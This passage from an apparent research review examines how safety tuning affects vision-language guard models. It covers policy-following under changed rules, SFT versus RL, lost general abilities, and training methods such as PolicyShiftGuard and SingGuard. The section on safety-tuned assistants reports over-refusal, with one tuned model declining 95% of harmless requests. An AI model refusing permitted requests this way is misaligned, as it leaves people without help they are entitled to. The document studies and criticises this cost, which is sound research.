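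Piao and colleagues report "severe accuracy drops on L1 and L2" in the opposite case, SFT on L5. Their own figures show drops of 6.8 points on L1 and 1.4 on L2, with small gains on L3 and L4.

The number of wrong verdicts makes this clearer. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*)

where *c* is the number of violations caught and *e* is the total number of errors. Both are whole numbers, and with 118 images only one pair fits each of the scores used here. Under L5, training cut the errors from 43 to 23. Under the other four policies combined, the base model made 210 errors in 472 verdicts and the trained model made 212. It made 13 more errors under L1 and L2, where it flagged too much, and 11 fewer under L3 and L4.

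The model got much better at the policy it was trained on and stayed about the same on the rest, as expected if the training did not transfer. The result is weaker evidence against erosion, because the base model was already wrong about half the time under L1, L2 and L3 and had little ability to lose.

SFT on L4 changed the model's behaviour under other policies more. The trained model flagged fewer images than the base model under both L1, the most permissive policy, and L5, the strictest. It approved 74 images under L1, compared with the base model's 56, and caught only 33 violations under L5, compared with 51. Its F1 under L5 fell by 12 points, but its total errors rose only from 43 to 47 because it also raised fewer false alarms.

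The RL runs all stayed close to the base model, which Piao and colleagues take as a sign that RL reduces overfitting. But these runs also gained only 2.5 to 4.3 points on the policies they were trained on. RL on L5 left 41 errors under L5 and 224 under the other policies, both more than SFT left. One possible reason is that this kind of RL learns nothing from an image when all the model's sampled answers give the same verdict. A fair test of whether RL preserves more would compare RL and SFT models that had learned the training policy equally well.

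Each row comes from a single run, so a difference of a dozen errors could be chance. The halving of errors under L5 and the collapse under L1 are too large to be chance.

### The same boards under opposite rules

Games allow a cleaner experiment because a researcher can reverse a rule and still know the right answer. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) built the VLM-Fix benchmark from Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. A model sees a finished board and has to name the winner or the loser. The prompt states either the standard rule or its inverse, under which three in a row loses or the player with fewer pieces wins. Each game has 300 boards, and each board appears under both rules, so only the rule can explain a difference in accuracy.

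Across 14 VLMs without extra training, accuracy averaged 67.1% under standard rules and 52.5% under inverse rules. The two models that Alam later trained with both SFT and RL scored below both averages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.1% under standard rules and 41.8% under inverse rules, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53.7% and 48.7%.

Each board is tested under two rules, so if a model ignored the rule, its two accuracies would add up to 100. They add up to 104.9 for the 7B model and 102.4 for the 3B model, so neither made much use of the stated rule. For GPT-5.2, they add up to 164.4.

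The wording of the labels explains part of this. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM, average accuracy under inverse rules rose to 63.1%. It fell back to 53.5% when the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome. With the made-up words, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 60% under standard rules and 59% under inverse ones. The model could apply an inverse rule to some extent, but the familiar words hid this ability. The word "unsafe" could have the same effect on a guard model when a policy permits something usually considered harmful.

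Alam then trained both Qwen models with SFT and with RL on three sets of 8,192 examples:

- D1 has all four games under standard rules only.
- D2 has all four games under inverse rules only.
- D3 has Tic-Tac-Toe and Reversi under both rules, with Connect Four and Dots and Boxes kept for testing.

Each test used 2,400 examples. Models trained on D1 or D2 did better than their base models on new boards under the rule they had learned, but worse under the opposite rule. SFT generally produced larger gains than RL, but also larger losses. After training on D3, both methods improved accuracy on the two new games, with RL doing better under standard rules and SFT under inverse rules.

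Much of the loss under the inverse rule could plausibly come from the models getting better at reading boards, rather than from erosion, because the base models hardly used the rule in the prompt to begin with. If training on D1 made a model 90% accurate under the standard rule and it ignored the rule in the prompt, it would be right only 10% of the time under the inverse rule, far below the base model's 41.8%. Testing the trained models with the made-up words would help to settle the matter, but Alam tested them with the original wording.

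D1 also shows how selective this kind of learning can be. Its examples include questions about both the winner and the loser of the same board, so a model has to use the question to answer correctly, but it never has to use the rule because the rule is always the standard one.

D3 is more encouraging for guards because its examples are matched pairs, in which the same board has opposite answers under the two rules. What the models learned from these pairs carried over to games they had not trained on. But the new games closely resemble the old ones. Connect Four is about making a row, like Tic-Tac-Toe, and Dots and Boxes is about having more of something, like Reversi. The closest equivalent for a guard would be learning exceptions for violence and then applying similar exceptions to nudity. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that has learned exceptions can also handle a new kind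 of rule relation, such as gating.

Another of Alam's experiments suggests that the effects of training transfer narrowly. Alam trained the models to count legs on simple drawings of animals, some with an unusual number of legs. On altered pictures of animals, which the base models always got wrong, the trained 7B model was right about 22% of the time and the trained 3B model 23% to 35%. Gains on other altered objects, such as logos and flags, were smaller and less consistent.

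### New rules for cards and street directions

The best-known claim that RL generalises better than SFT comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained the VLM Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule stated in the prompt.

In the card game, the model sees four cards and must combine their numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks also have a text-only version.

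The SFT and RL runs started from the same model and used the same amount of computation. Under the new rules, the table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Cards, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
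| Navigation, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

SFT hurt performance under the new rule every time, and RL improved it every time. After SFT, performance on text-only navigation fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, the clearest case in these experiments of training removing a behaviour the starting model had. This doesn't show that the model lost the ability, because a model that can work out the route still gets no credit if it answers "north" when the task accepts only "left" or "right".

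The results from the visual card game are harder to interpret. SFT performed poorly there even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this. Chu and colleagues found that longer SFT made the model worse at recognising the cards, so its low score under the new rule may partly reflect errors in recognising them.

The RL runs started from a model that had already gone through some SFT, because the original model's answers were too disorganised for RL to score. When the model had gone through too much SFT, however, it kept following the training rule even after RL. A guard trained with long SFT under one policy before RL, as GuardReasoner-VL is, could have the same problem. The RL runs also used a checking program that reported the model's mistakes and let it try again. In the text-only card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten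 checking steps but by only 0.5 with one. A guard normally gives one verdict and receives no such feedback.

### Later challenges to the claim about SFT

Several later papers argue that the training data, more than SFT itself, caused these failures. Lin and colleagues, whose Sokoban experiment showed models ignoring instructions that never varied in training, also repeated the card game with text-only models. Ordinary SFT again did badly when the face cards changed value. Models trained on prompts that gave the face cards a variety of values did much better on values they had never seen. Keeping the trained model close to its base helped less than varying the prompts. This suggests that limiting how far a guard moves from its base is a poor substitute for training it on several policies.

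SFT matched or beat RL in these tests when the training data had both varied prompts and answers with worked reasoning. But the reasoning came from a model already trained with RL on the same tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL than that RL is unnecessary.

The number of passes through the training data also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained text models on mathematics problems with long written reasoning, which they note was absent from the training answers in the earlier card and navigation experiments. Qwen3-14B-Base followed instructions correctly 64.2% of the time before training and 59.8% after one pass through the data. With eight passes and the same number of updates, it reached 68.9%. Testing only the one-pass model would therefore have shown a loss that more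 passes can reverse.

Longer training doesn't always reverse the decline. InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family, scored 46.9% after eight passes, still below its starting score of 51.1%. In the Sokoban experiment, more training made models worse at following new instructions, probably because the prompts never varied. A guard trained under a fixed policy is closer to the Sokoban case.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also finds that SFT generalises worse than RL when its examples cover too few solution methods. Larger datasets help because they include more of the rare methods. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), finds that SFT before RL helps only under some conditions, although it describes the common view as being that SFT supplies basic reasoning behaviour and RL refines it. The slogan "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes"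 is therefore too broad. SFT on a single fixed rule often produces a model that ignores changes to the rule, but training on varied rules prevents much of this.

### What games can show about moderation

This pattern held for several models and tasks, with and without images, so it doesn't depend on cards or boards. It is reasonable to expect the same of a guard model whose written policy never changes during training.

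The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Reversing the rule of a game changes every answer, so a model that ignores the change gets every answer wrong. A policy edit usually changes only some decisions. Deleting the news exception from the injury policy changes three of the eight example decisions, and on a real platform it would affect a far smaller share of posts, so a guard that ignored the edit could still have a high overall score.

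Games also leave out much of what makes moderation hard. Each game has one rule that applies to every case, with no exceptions and no thresholds that depend on the audience, and the board always contains enough information to decide. A model could pass all these tests and still fail to notice that a post's purpose is unknown.

In moderation too, a small experiment suggests that a text guard can learn to use the policies of one benchmark without getting much better at reading policies in general. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a 0.6B guard, one of them trained on additional examples that included written policies. With this training, the score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on new examples from the same benchmark as those policies, but barely changed on two other benchmarks, DynaBench and ATBench. The added examples came from a single domain, so the result doesn't rule out broader transfer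 from more varied policies, such as the extra ones that Song and colleagues wrote to stop their guard from memorising fixed answers.

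## General abilities before and after safety tuning

Applying a written rule to a photograph takes general skills, such as following instructions and working out what the picture shows. If guard training damages those skills, it probably makes the model worse at applying policies too. The clearest measurement of such damage is QwenGuard-7B's average score on ordinary image questions, which fell by more than a third. Some of that fall comes from the form of its answers, though, so it isn't clear how much ability the guard lost.

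### QwenGuard-7B on ordinary questions

Piao and colleagues ran QwenGuard-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four benchmarks that don't test safety. MMMU has university-level questions that involve images, RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes, BLINK tests basic visual perception, and MMT-Bench covers a wide range of tasks. They also tested the version of SafeGuard-VL that they trained with RL alone on QwenGuard-7B's data.

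| Benchmark | Base model | QwenGuard-7B (SFT) | RL on the same data | Unusable answers that would explain QwenGuard's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 45.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 20% |
| RealWorldQA | 68.5 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 17% |
| BLINK | 54.66 | 12.05 | 53.6 | 78% |
| MMT-Bench | 59.6 | 38.9 | 60.8 | 35% |
| Average | 56.92 | 35.98 | 57.02 | |

BLINK accounts for half of the guard's total loss, but lost ability alone can't explain a score as low as 12.05. BLINK's questions are multiple choice with up to four options, so a model that had lost all relevant ability and guessed at random would still get at least 25%. Either the guard systematically picks wrong options or, much more plausibly, many of its answers were not options at all.

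The last column of the table gives the percentage of answers that the scoring program would have to find unusable if the guard had kept all of its base model's ability and lost marks only for such answers. On BLINK, this is 78%. A guard with no ability left, guessing among four options whenever it gave a usable answer, would also get the BLINK score of 12.05 if 52% of its answers were unusable. The score is therefore good evidence of a format problem but almost no evidence about whether the guard kept its ability. The other three scores are less extreme, and either format problems or a real loss of ability could explain them entirely.

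QwenGuard-7B's answer to the traffic question mentioned earlier shows the problem. Piao and colleagues asked how many incoming cars were in a picture of a street, offered the choices 0, 1 and 2, and told the model to reply with only a letter. It wrote a paragraph stating that the picture violated none of its safety categories. The answer would also have been wrong under more lenient scoring, because the paragraph mentions "no indication of any incoming cars" and the right answer was one. But that phrase closely resembles the stock wording of the guard's rationales, so it may not reflect any attempt to count.

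RL on the same data left the average score on the general benchmarks unchanged. It also produced a smaller gain on LlavaGuard's own test, about 15 points compared with 27 for SFT. The smaller gain does not fully explain the unchanged average, because at SFT's ratio of loss to gain, RL would still have lost about 11 points on the general benchmarks.

### Covered abilities and deleted ones

Researchers have studied whether fine-tuning deletes abilities or hides them, mostly in text models small enough to control completely. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to count how often certain letters occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*, using strings in which *b* often occurred exactly once more than *a*. On those strings, the model could get the right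 answer by counting *a*, as before, and adding one.

That seems to be roughly what it learned. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and got worse at its new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could usually still recover the number of *a*s. Fine-tuning makes a small addition, which the researchers call a "wrapper" around the old ability.

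Their third method, reverse fine-tuning, retrains the model on its original task and measures how quickly the old behaviour returns. The test needs a control, because a model can also learn a task from scratch. They ran it with a control on language models that write simple children's stories. After fine-tuning against plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen twists in its original training. Thirty steps of retraining raised the rate to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81% against 75%, so only the early difference in speed is evidence that the ability had survived.

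At the higher of the two fine-tuning learning rates that Jain and colleagues tried, the probes sometimes recovered less of the old ability, and in some models the underlying computation changed. Whether training hides or removes a guard's ability may therefore depend on how aggressively the developer trains the guard.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model that stops answering questions correctly has forgotten the facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, university and employer. They trained a model on written statements describing 100,000 of them, then on questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

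To check whether the model had forgotten the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had forgotten the facts in the second half would still score close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% after the first 150 steps of the new training and 96% at the end, which shows that it had kept almost all of the facts but stopped using them.

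A similar effect appeared in a real assistant, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its safety score from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence than the birthday result because the score only measures resistance to harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would score equally well.

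A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), attributes these reversible losses to changes in the first few tokens of the answer. This explanation is plausible for QwenGuard-7B, which learned to start every answer with the opening of a JSON record. If it's right, an operator could recover much of the loss by starting the guard's answer with words such as "The correct option is" and letting it continue.

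### Testing a guard for masked policy reading

Applying a written policy is more like a general skill, such as counting letters, than like recalling separate facts, such as birthdays. Practice on some policies can teach a model to apply others, so a guard model that improves after retraining on policy questions may have learned the skill during that retraining. Splitting the material into two halves, as Zheng and colleagues did, can't rule this out, because that method works only for facts that are independent of each other.

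A better check would be to retrain the guard briefly on ordinary picture questions that contain no policies, then repeat the policy swaps. This training could restore the habit of answering in the requested form, but it couldn't teach the guard how exceptions work. If the guard's score on the swaps rose to its base model's level, that would mean safety tuning had masked the ability. If it stayed low while the general scores recovered, safety tuning would more likely have eroded the ability. Zheng and colleagues found that training on unrelated tasks can restore an old skill.

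The results from Piao and colleagues give some reason to expect masking. The base model and the RL model have similar scores on both the general benchmarks and SafeEditBench, while QwenGuard-7B scores far below them on both. A single cause could explain both gaps. Unusable answers are the obvious candidate because they certainly affected the BLINK scores, but damage to general instruction following would produce the same pattern.

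### Over-refusal in safety-tuned assistants

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of safety tuning in more detail for assistants, which learn to refuse requests, than for models that classify content. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a VLM that reasons before it answers. They compared two existing SFT methods, VLGuard and Think-in-Safety, with their own RL method, SafeGRPO. VLGuard uses a curated set of safety examples with images, and Think-in-Safety uses examples that include written reasoning about safety.

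MOSSBench measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that an assistant declines. The general average covers five benchmarks, including ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions) and POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture).

| Tuning | Harmless requests refused | General average | ScienceQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 78.0 | 91.9 | 87.4 |
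| VLGuard (SFT) | 95.0% | 16.9 | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| Think-in-Safety (SFT) | 64.0% | 52.0 | 39.5 | 63.2 |
| SafeGRPO (RL) | 20.0% | 78.8 | 93.3 | 88.2 |

VLGuard tuning raised the model's average safety score against attempts to trick it from 89.3 to 97.0 out of 100, but the tuned model refused 95% of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score close to 100, so the gain is weak evidence that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. SafeGRPO provides much better evidence of that improvement, because it reached 99.0 without refusing more harmless requests.

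General scores again fall below what guessing would give, which is about 50 on POPE. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the tuned model no longer following the answer format that the benchmarks require, and partly to overfitting on safety data. The model refuses so readily that it may also refuse some ordinary questions.

The results for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking support the format explanation. After Think-in-Safety tuning, the 4B model lost 10 points on ScienceQA and 54 on POPE, while the 8B model lost 52 and 24. It is hard to see why the same training would make the larger model lose five times as much science knowledge but less than half as much ability to recognise objects. Erratic changes in each model's answer format would explain this more easily.

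The format of the answers can't explain the over-refusal, because a separate AI model judged them and counted any direct attempt to help as compliance, whatever its form. Over-refusal by an assistant is the nearest equivalent to a guard blocking the news photograph because it shows a wound.

### Safety lost to reasoning training

Improving reasoning can also reduce safety. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Reason Safely*, found that VLMs trained to reason at length produce more harmful content. They give two causes. The models rely less on the image as they reason, so they miss risks that depend on image and text together. Their reasoning may also start badly or become less cautious as it continues.

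Their remedy, Policy-Guided Safety Tuning, begins with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that refers to explicit safety policies. A second stage trains the model to prefer answers that are safe but also helpful and informative, which is meant to reduce oversensitive, repetitive refusals. They report far fewer harmful outputs and "competitive" performance on general tasks. This shows that a model can be trained to reason about a safety policy without losing much general ability. The model may still not follow a different policy, since it could have learned to cite a rule as a fixed part of its answer.

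*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) suggests that reasoning training mostly masks safe behaviour. Its method, SafeThink, monitors the model's reasoning and inserts a short safety prompt when the reasoning turns unsafe. On one attack benchmark, this cut the success rate of attacks on LlamaV-o1 from 63.3% to 5.7%. SafeThink doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must still have been able to respond safely. This is some of the most direct evidence of masking in VLMs, although it concerns refusals and not the use of written rules.

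### Refusing to point

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues reported a large gain in safety and a small loss in general abilities. Visual grounding means marking a place in an image with a point or a box, which a robot or a program can then act on. The researchers made harmful requests and asked for answers either in words or as a location. One request was to identify the area of a room where someone could inject drugs unnoticed.

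Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of such requests from the VLSU benchmark when they called for a written answer, but only 9.7% when they called for a box. In another model, VisionReasoner-7B, the written reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of requests that relied on social stereotypes, yet the final answer marked someone in over 99% of them. The model could recognise the problem, but its final answer didn't reflect this. A guard's verdict could similarly fail to reflect sound policy reasoning.

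Shayegani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with SFT. Refusal of harmful VLSU requests for a location rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, while success on PointArena, a test of ordinary pointing, stayed at about 65%. On requests to find a target for harm in robot-safety scenes, a domain absent from the training data, refusal rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. Refusal of harmless VLSU requests for a location also rose, from 1.0% to 3.7%.

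The side effects were larger on less familiar material. On MOSSBench, over-refusal rose by more than half, from 15.3% to 24.7%, though it stayed far below the 95% that Rong and colleagues measured after VLGuard tuning. PointArena also tests a skill that the training data included, so its steady score doesn't show that the model kept skills the data left out.

### Why the cost varies so much

SFT reduced general abilities by very different amounts in the studies by Rong and colleagues and Shayegani and colleagues, although their settings were similar. Both groups left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, tuned the language model for three passes in batches of eight examples, and used similar learning rates. The study with the smaller reduction used the higher rate. Rong and colleagues used the Thinking version of the model and broader tests, which may explain some of the difference,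 but much of it probably comes from the training data.

Shayegani and colleagues trained the Qwen3-VL-8B model described above on only about 120 harmful requests paired with refusals. They mixed these with 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks and well over a thousand harmless requests, using the base model's correct answers as targets for the harmless requests. When they removed this harmless material, the model refused nearly every harmful request for a location, but it also refused every harmless request in their test of social bias.

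This protection depends on the form of the examples, and what the model learned in one form of answer did not reliably carry over to the other. When the researchers kept the harmless requests for locations but removed all safety examples with written answers, over-refusal on MOSSBench, which calls for written answers, rose to 55.0%. Training only on written refusals made the model refuse more harmful questions when it answered in words but fewer when it had to point.

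Another of their experiments tested the effect of output format. When they removed every training example that taught the model to give real coordinates, PointArena success fell from 65.4% to 6.7%. They then repeated the run with the same examples but rewrote the refusals to keep the usual format for locations, with a meaningless box in the corner of the image, and success was 52.5%. This is strong evidence that a model can appear to lose a skill because it has learned to answer in another form.

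Piao and colleagues likewise found that the caption stage of SafeGuard-VL lowered the general average by only 3.6 points, compared with 21 for QwenGuard-7B, although it used roughly twenty times as many examples. The base model already describes pictures, whereas a safety assessment in JSON is a new response to almost any prompt. Training on descriptions that the base model had written without help lowered the average slightly less, by 2.4 points. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) even reports a rise of 0.83% across five general benchmarks after SFT on safety reasoning about several images at once.

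RL did not measurably reduce general abilities in either comparison with SFT, but only Piao and colleagues used the same data for both methods. Besides using different data, SafeGRPO used a tenth of the SFT methods' learning rate, penalised moving away from the starting model, and favoured helpful answers to safe requests in its reward. It also gave no reward for answers in the wrong format, which may explain much of its advantage.

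A model trained on its own answers can still over-refuse, depending on what those answers contain. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) generates safety examples by giving the base model guidance and recording its response, instead of copying a teacher model. In a test with the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT, telling the model the correct final answer made its responses safer but increased over-refusal. A general safety instruction kept over-refusal low but improved safety only a little.

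A guard developer who uses SFT can probably avoid much of the loss of general ability seen in QwenGuard-7B by adding ordinary image questions and answers to the training data. This protection is very specific to the form of the examples, so the guard might still be able to count cars but lose the ability to apply an exception to a policy rule.

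## Training methods meant to keep models reading the policy

Including ordinary picture questions in the training data preserves the skills those questions exercise, so a developer who wants a guard to apply exceptions probably has to train it on exceptions. Several groups now take a similar approach with guards that receive the policy as an input. Most of their training data label the same content differently under different rules. The best evidence that this works is that PolicyShiftGuard clearly outperforms its exact base model on policies that were not in its training data. Tests of the other methods used easier policy changes or lacked a suitable base model for comparison.

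### PolicyShiftGuard: labels from executable rules

Song and colleagues label their training images in the same way as their benchmark, with a program that applies each policy to facts on which three VLMs have voted. Some facts are triggers, which can activate a ban, and others are exemptions, which can lift it. For nudity, one clause of the social media policy is

block if exposed nudity AND NOT (artwork OR cultural or sporting context)

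The policy for medical reference material allows exemptions only for a medical or educational context, so a classical painting of a nude is allowed on social media but not in a medical archive. Once the VLMs have described an image, the developers can relabel it under any new policy by running another rule, which makes matched pairs easy to produce.

The first training stage is SFT on 3,000 prompts, each with an image and seven policies, one per risk category. The target answer is "false" if every policy permits the image, or "true" followed by the number of a category whose policy blocks it. Song and colleagues shuffle the policies and their identifiers in each prompt and change the target to match. Violence might be category 02 in one prompt and 05 in the next, so the model has to look up the number in the prompt.

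The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Song and colleagues wrote 14 extra policies for this stage, including one for a museum archive and one for a dating app, and kept them out of the benchmark. Training makes one pass through the pairs at a tenth of the first stage's learning rate.

### The loss on matched pairs

The second stage adds a margin loss to the ordinary log loss:

max(0, *m* − [*s*(unsafe | blocking policy) − *s*(unsafe | permitting policy)])

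Here *s* is the model's score for answering "unsafe" and *m* is the margin, the gap that training requires between the two scores. Suppose *m* is 1 and the model answers "unsafe" whenever *s* is above zero.

| Score under blocking policy | Score under permitting policy | Gap | Loss | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 | Unsafe, unsafe |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Unsafe, unsafe |
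| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | Unsafe, unsafe |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Unsafe, unsafe |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | Unsafe, safe |

A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, as in the first row, so its loss is *m* on every pair, whatever that score is. The model can reduce the loss only by scoring the image higher under the blocking policy than under the permitting one.

This loss isn't enough by itself. In the fourth row, the gap is large enough to make the loss zero, but the model still blocks the image under the policy that permits it. Song and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the model towards the correct verdict for each prompt, and another that helps it name the right category.

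### Results on familiar and new policies

Half of the benchmark uses the 16 policies from the first training stage, and the other half uses 12 held-out policies. The table gives accuracy, F1 and the shift score (PSS) for each half.

| Model | Familiar: accuracy | F1 | PSS | New: accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (base) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 2.0 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 2.7 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 85.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
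| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 54.5 | 29.0 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 86.8 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

The 7B model's shift score, averaged over the two halves, rises from 4.8 to 72.1. This is strong evidence of transfer because the comparison uses the exact base model and the test images don't appear in training.

On new policies, the tuned 3B model distinguishes violations from permitted cases much better than its base model does, even though its F1 is lower (47.8 against 56.1). Accuracy and F1 together imply that the base model flagged about 62% of the cases it should have blocked and 58% of those it should have permitted, so its verdicts hardly depended on the policy. The tuned model flagged about 36% and 13%, which means it missed almost two thirds of the violations. The 7B model flagged about 61% and 21%.

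The held-out policies are new only in a limited sense, because they combine the same kinds of fact as the training policies, such as whether an image is a news record or shows a weapon. Most also have the same form, a list of banned things with exemptions. The exception is the identity-check policy, which blocks everything except identity documents and bank cards. PolicyShiftGuard-7B gets only 15.3% of the privacy cases under this policy right, while Gemini 3 Flash gets 92.0%. These 150 cases account for about 127 of PolicyShiftGuard-7B's 301 errors on held-out policies, and its accuracy on the other held-out cases is close to 80%. The shift score probably leaves these 150 cases out, because it needs an opposing privacy policy and the held-out half has only one privacy policy.

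PolicyShiftGuard-7B also scores 61.7 on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for its base model. Another group built SafeEditBench with its own policies, so training on varied policies can help with policies written by other people.

### How much each stage contributes

Most of PolicyShiftGuard's gain comes from the first stage, which alone brings the 7B model's average shift score to 70.3. The second stage lowers the score on familiar policies from 83.1 to 73.8 and raises it on new ones from 57.5 to 70.4. For the 3B model, the second stage raises the average shift score only from 64.2 to 64.8.

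Shuffling the policies raises the 7B model's average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowers its shift score on new policies from about 67 to 57.5. After both stages, the shift score on new policies is only about three points higher than after plain SFT with the policies in a fixed order, while average F1 is 11 points higher.

The pair loss is very important in the second stage. Without it, the 7B model finishes with an average F1 of 59.2 instead of 76.9, and the 3B model with 56.1 instead of 66.7. The 7B model scored 72.9 before the second stage, so training it on matched pairs without this loss made it worse.

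The shortcut argument doesn't predict that harm. Ordinary log loss already penalises a model for ignoring the policy on matched pairs, so the model should have learned the difference from it, if less efficiently. The second stage may have made the model answer "safe" or "unsafe" more often overall, which can change F1 a lot without much change in policy reading. Each result also comes from a single training run. Song and colleagues' repeated evaluations all use the same trained model, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

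The experiment doesn't cleanly compare matched pairs with varied policies either. The first stage has 3,000 prompts for only 1,703 images, and in two thirds of the prompts, changing the policy can reverse the answer. This stage probably already includes many images under opposing policies, which would help explain why it works so well.

### SingGuard: checking the active rules one by one

Ant Group's *SingGuard*, released in June 2026, was trained on a much larger dataset, with roughly 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples that include images. Its developers vary the rules that accompany a piece of content. They show the full policy, part of it or a single rule, and they reword or merge rules. They also widen a rule, add an exemption, require more evidence or change which rule has priority, then relabel the content under the changed rules.

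In its slow mode, the guard gives an initial verdict and then marks each active rule as hit, not hit or not applicable. It ends with a final answer that names the broken rule. The fast mode skips the reasoning. A hybrid mode starts with the verdict and continues only if the guard's confidence in it is below a threshold.

When a model gives its verdict first, the reasoning that follows may only justify that verdict. During RL, the developers therefore exclude the first word of the answer from the update and base the reward on the final answer, with 0.8 for the right verdict and 0.2 for the right category or rule. A model that starts with "safe", finds a broken rule and ends with "unsafe" can still earn the full reward.

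SingGuard-Bench, released with the model, has 56,340 examples, including 2,000 that test policy changes. The table below gives accuracy on the four kinds of policy test, each with 500 examples. Qwen3-VL-8B is probably the base model of SingGuard-8B.

| Content | Active rules | Correct answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unsafe | A new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
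| Normally safe | None applies | Safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Normally unsafe | None applies | Safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Normally safe | A new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Average | | | 64.7 | 72.0 | 74.2 |

SingGuard is much better than Qwen3-VL-8B at enforcing a new ban. In its slow mode, it catches 57.0% of normally safe content that a new rule forbids, compared with 38.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But it is no better at approving normally unsafe content when no active rule forbids it (72.2% against 73.8%). The training should therefore help an operator who adds a rule, but it may not help one who deletes a rule.

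Across the four groups, slow SingGuard flags about 66% of violations and 18% of permitted content, compared with 45% and 16% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a greater tendency to flag content doesn't fully explain the gain. However, the test only measures whether the guard can tell if any of a few rules covers the content, not how well it handles the exemptions and priorities that its developers put into the training data.

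*LLaVAShield* (2025), which presents a guard for conversations with images, reports a similar result for deletions. When the developers removed every policy category that a conversation might have violated, the guard changed its verdict to safe. They conclude that it doesn't rely on "rigid pattern matching". A guard that only checked whether a category was active would change its verdict in the same way, so this is weak evidence that the guard can apply an exception within a category.

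SafeVision (2025) is an image guard that, according to *SingGuard*, follows dynamic policies and explains its decisions. It does not appear in the results tables for SingGuard or PolicyShiftGuard, so those results don't show how it compares with either model.

### Shieldstral: the policy as a yes-or-no question

Shieldstral is an open-weight 3B guard model from Mistral. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026), an operator writes the policy as a single question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and can add instructions about strictness or a definition of unsafe content. The model compares its scores for "yes" and "no" and returns a number between 0 and 1.

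The *Shieldstral* technical report (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes training on about 54 million samples. For 4.4 million of them, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. The developers then paired the same text with a question about each rule, one answered "yes" and the other "no". As in PolicyShiftGuard's matched pairs, the content stays the same while the correct answer changes.

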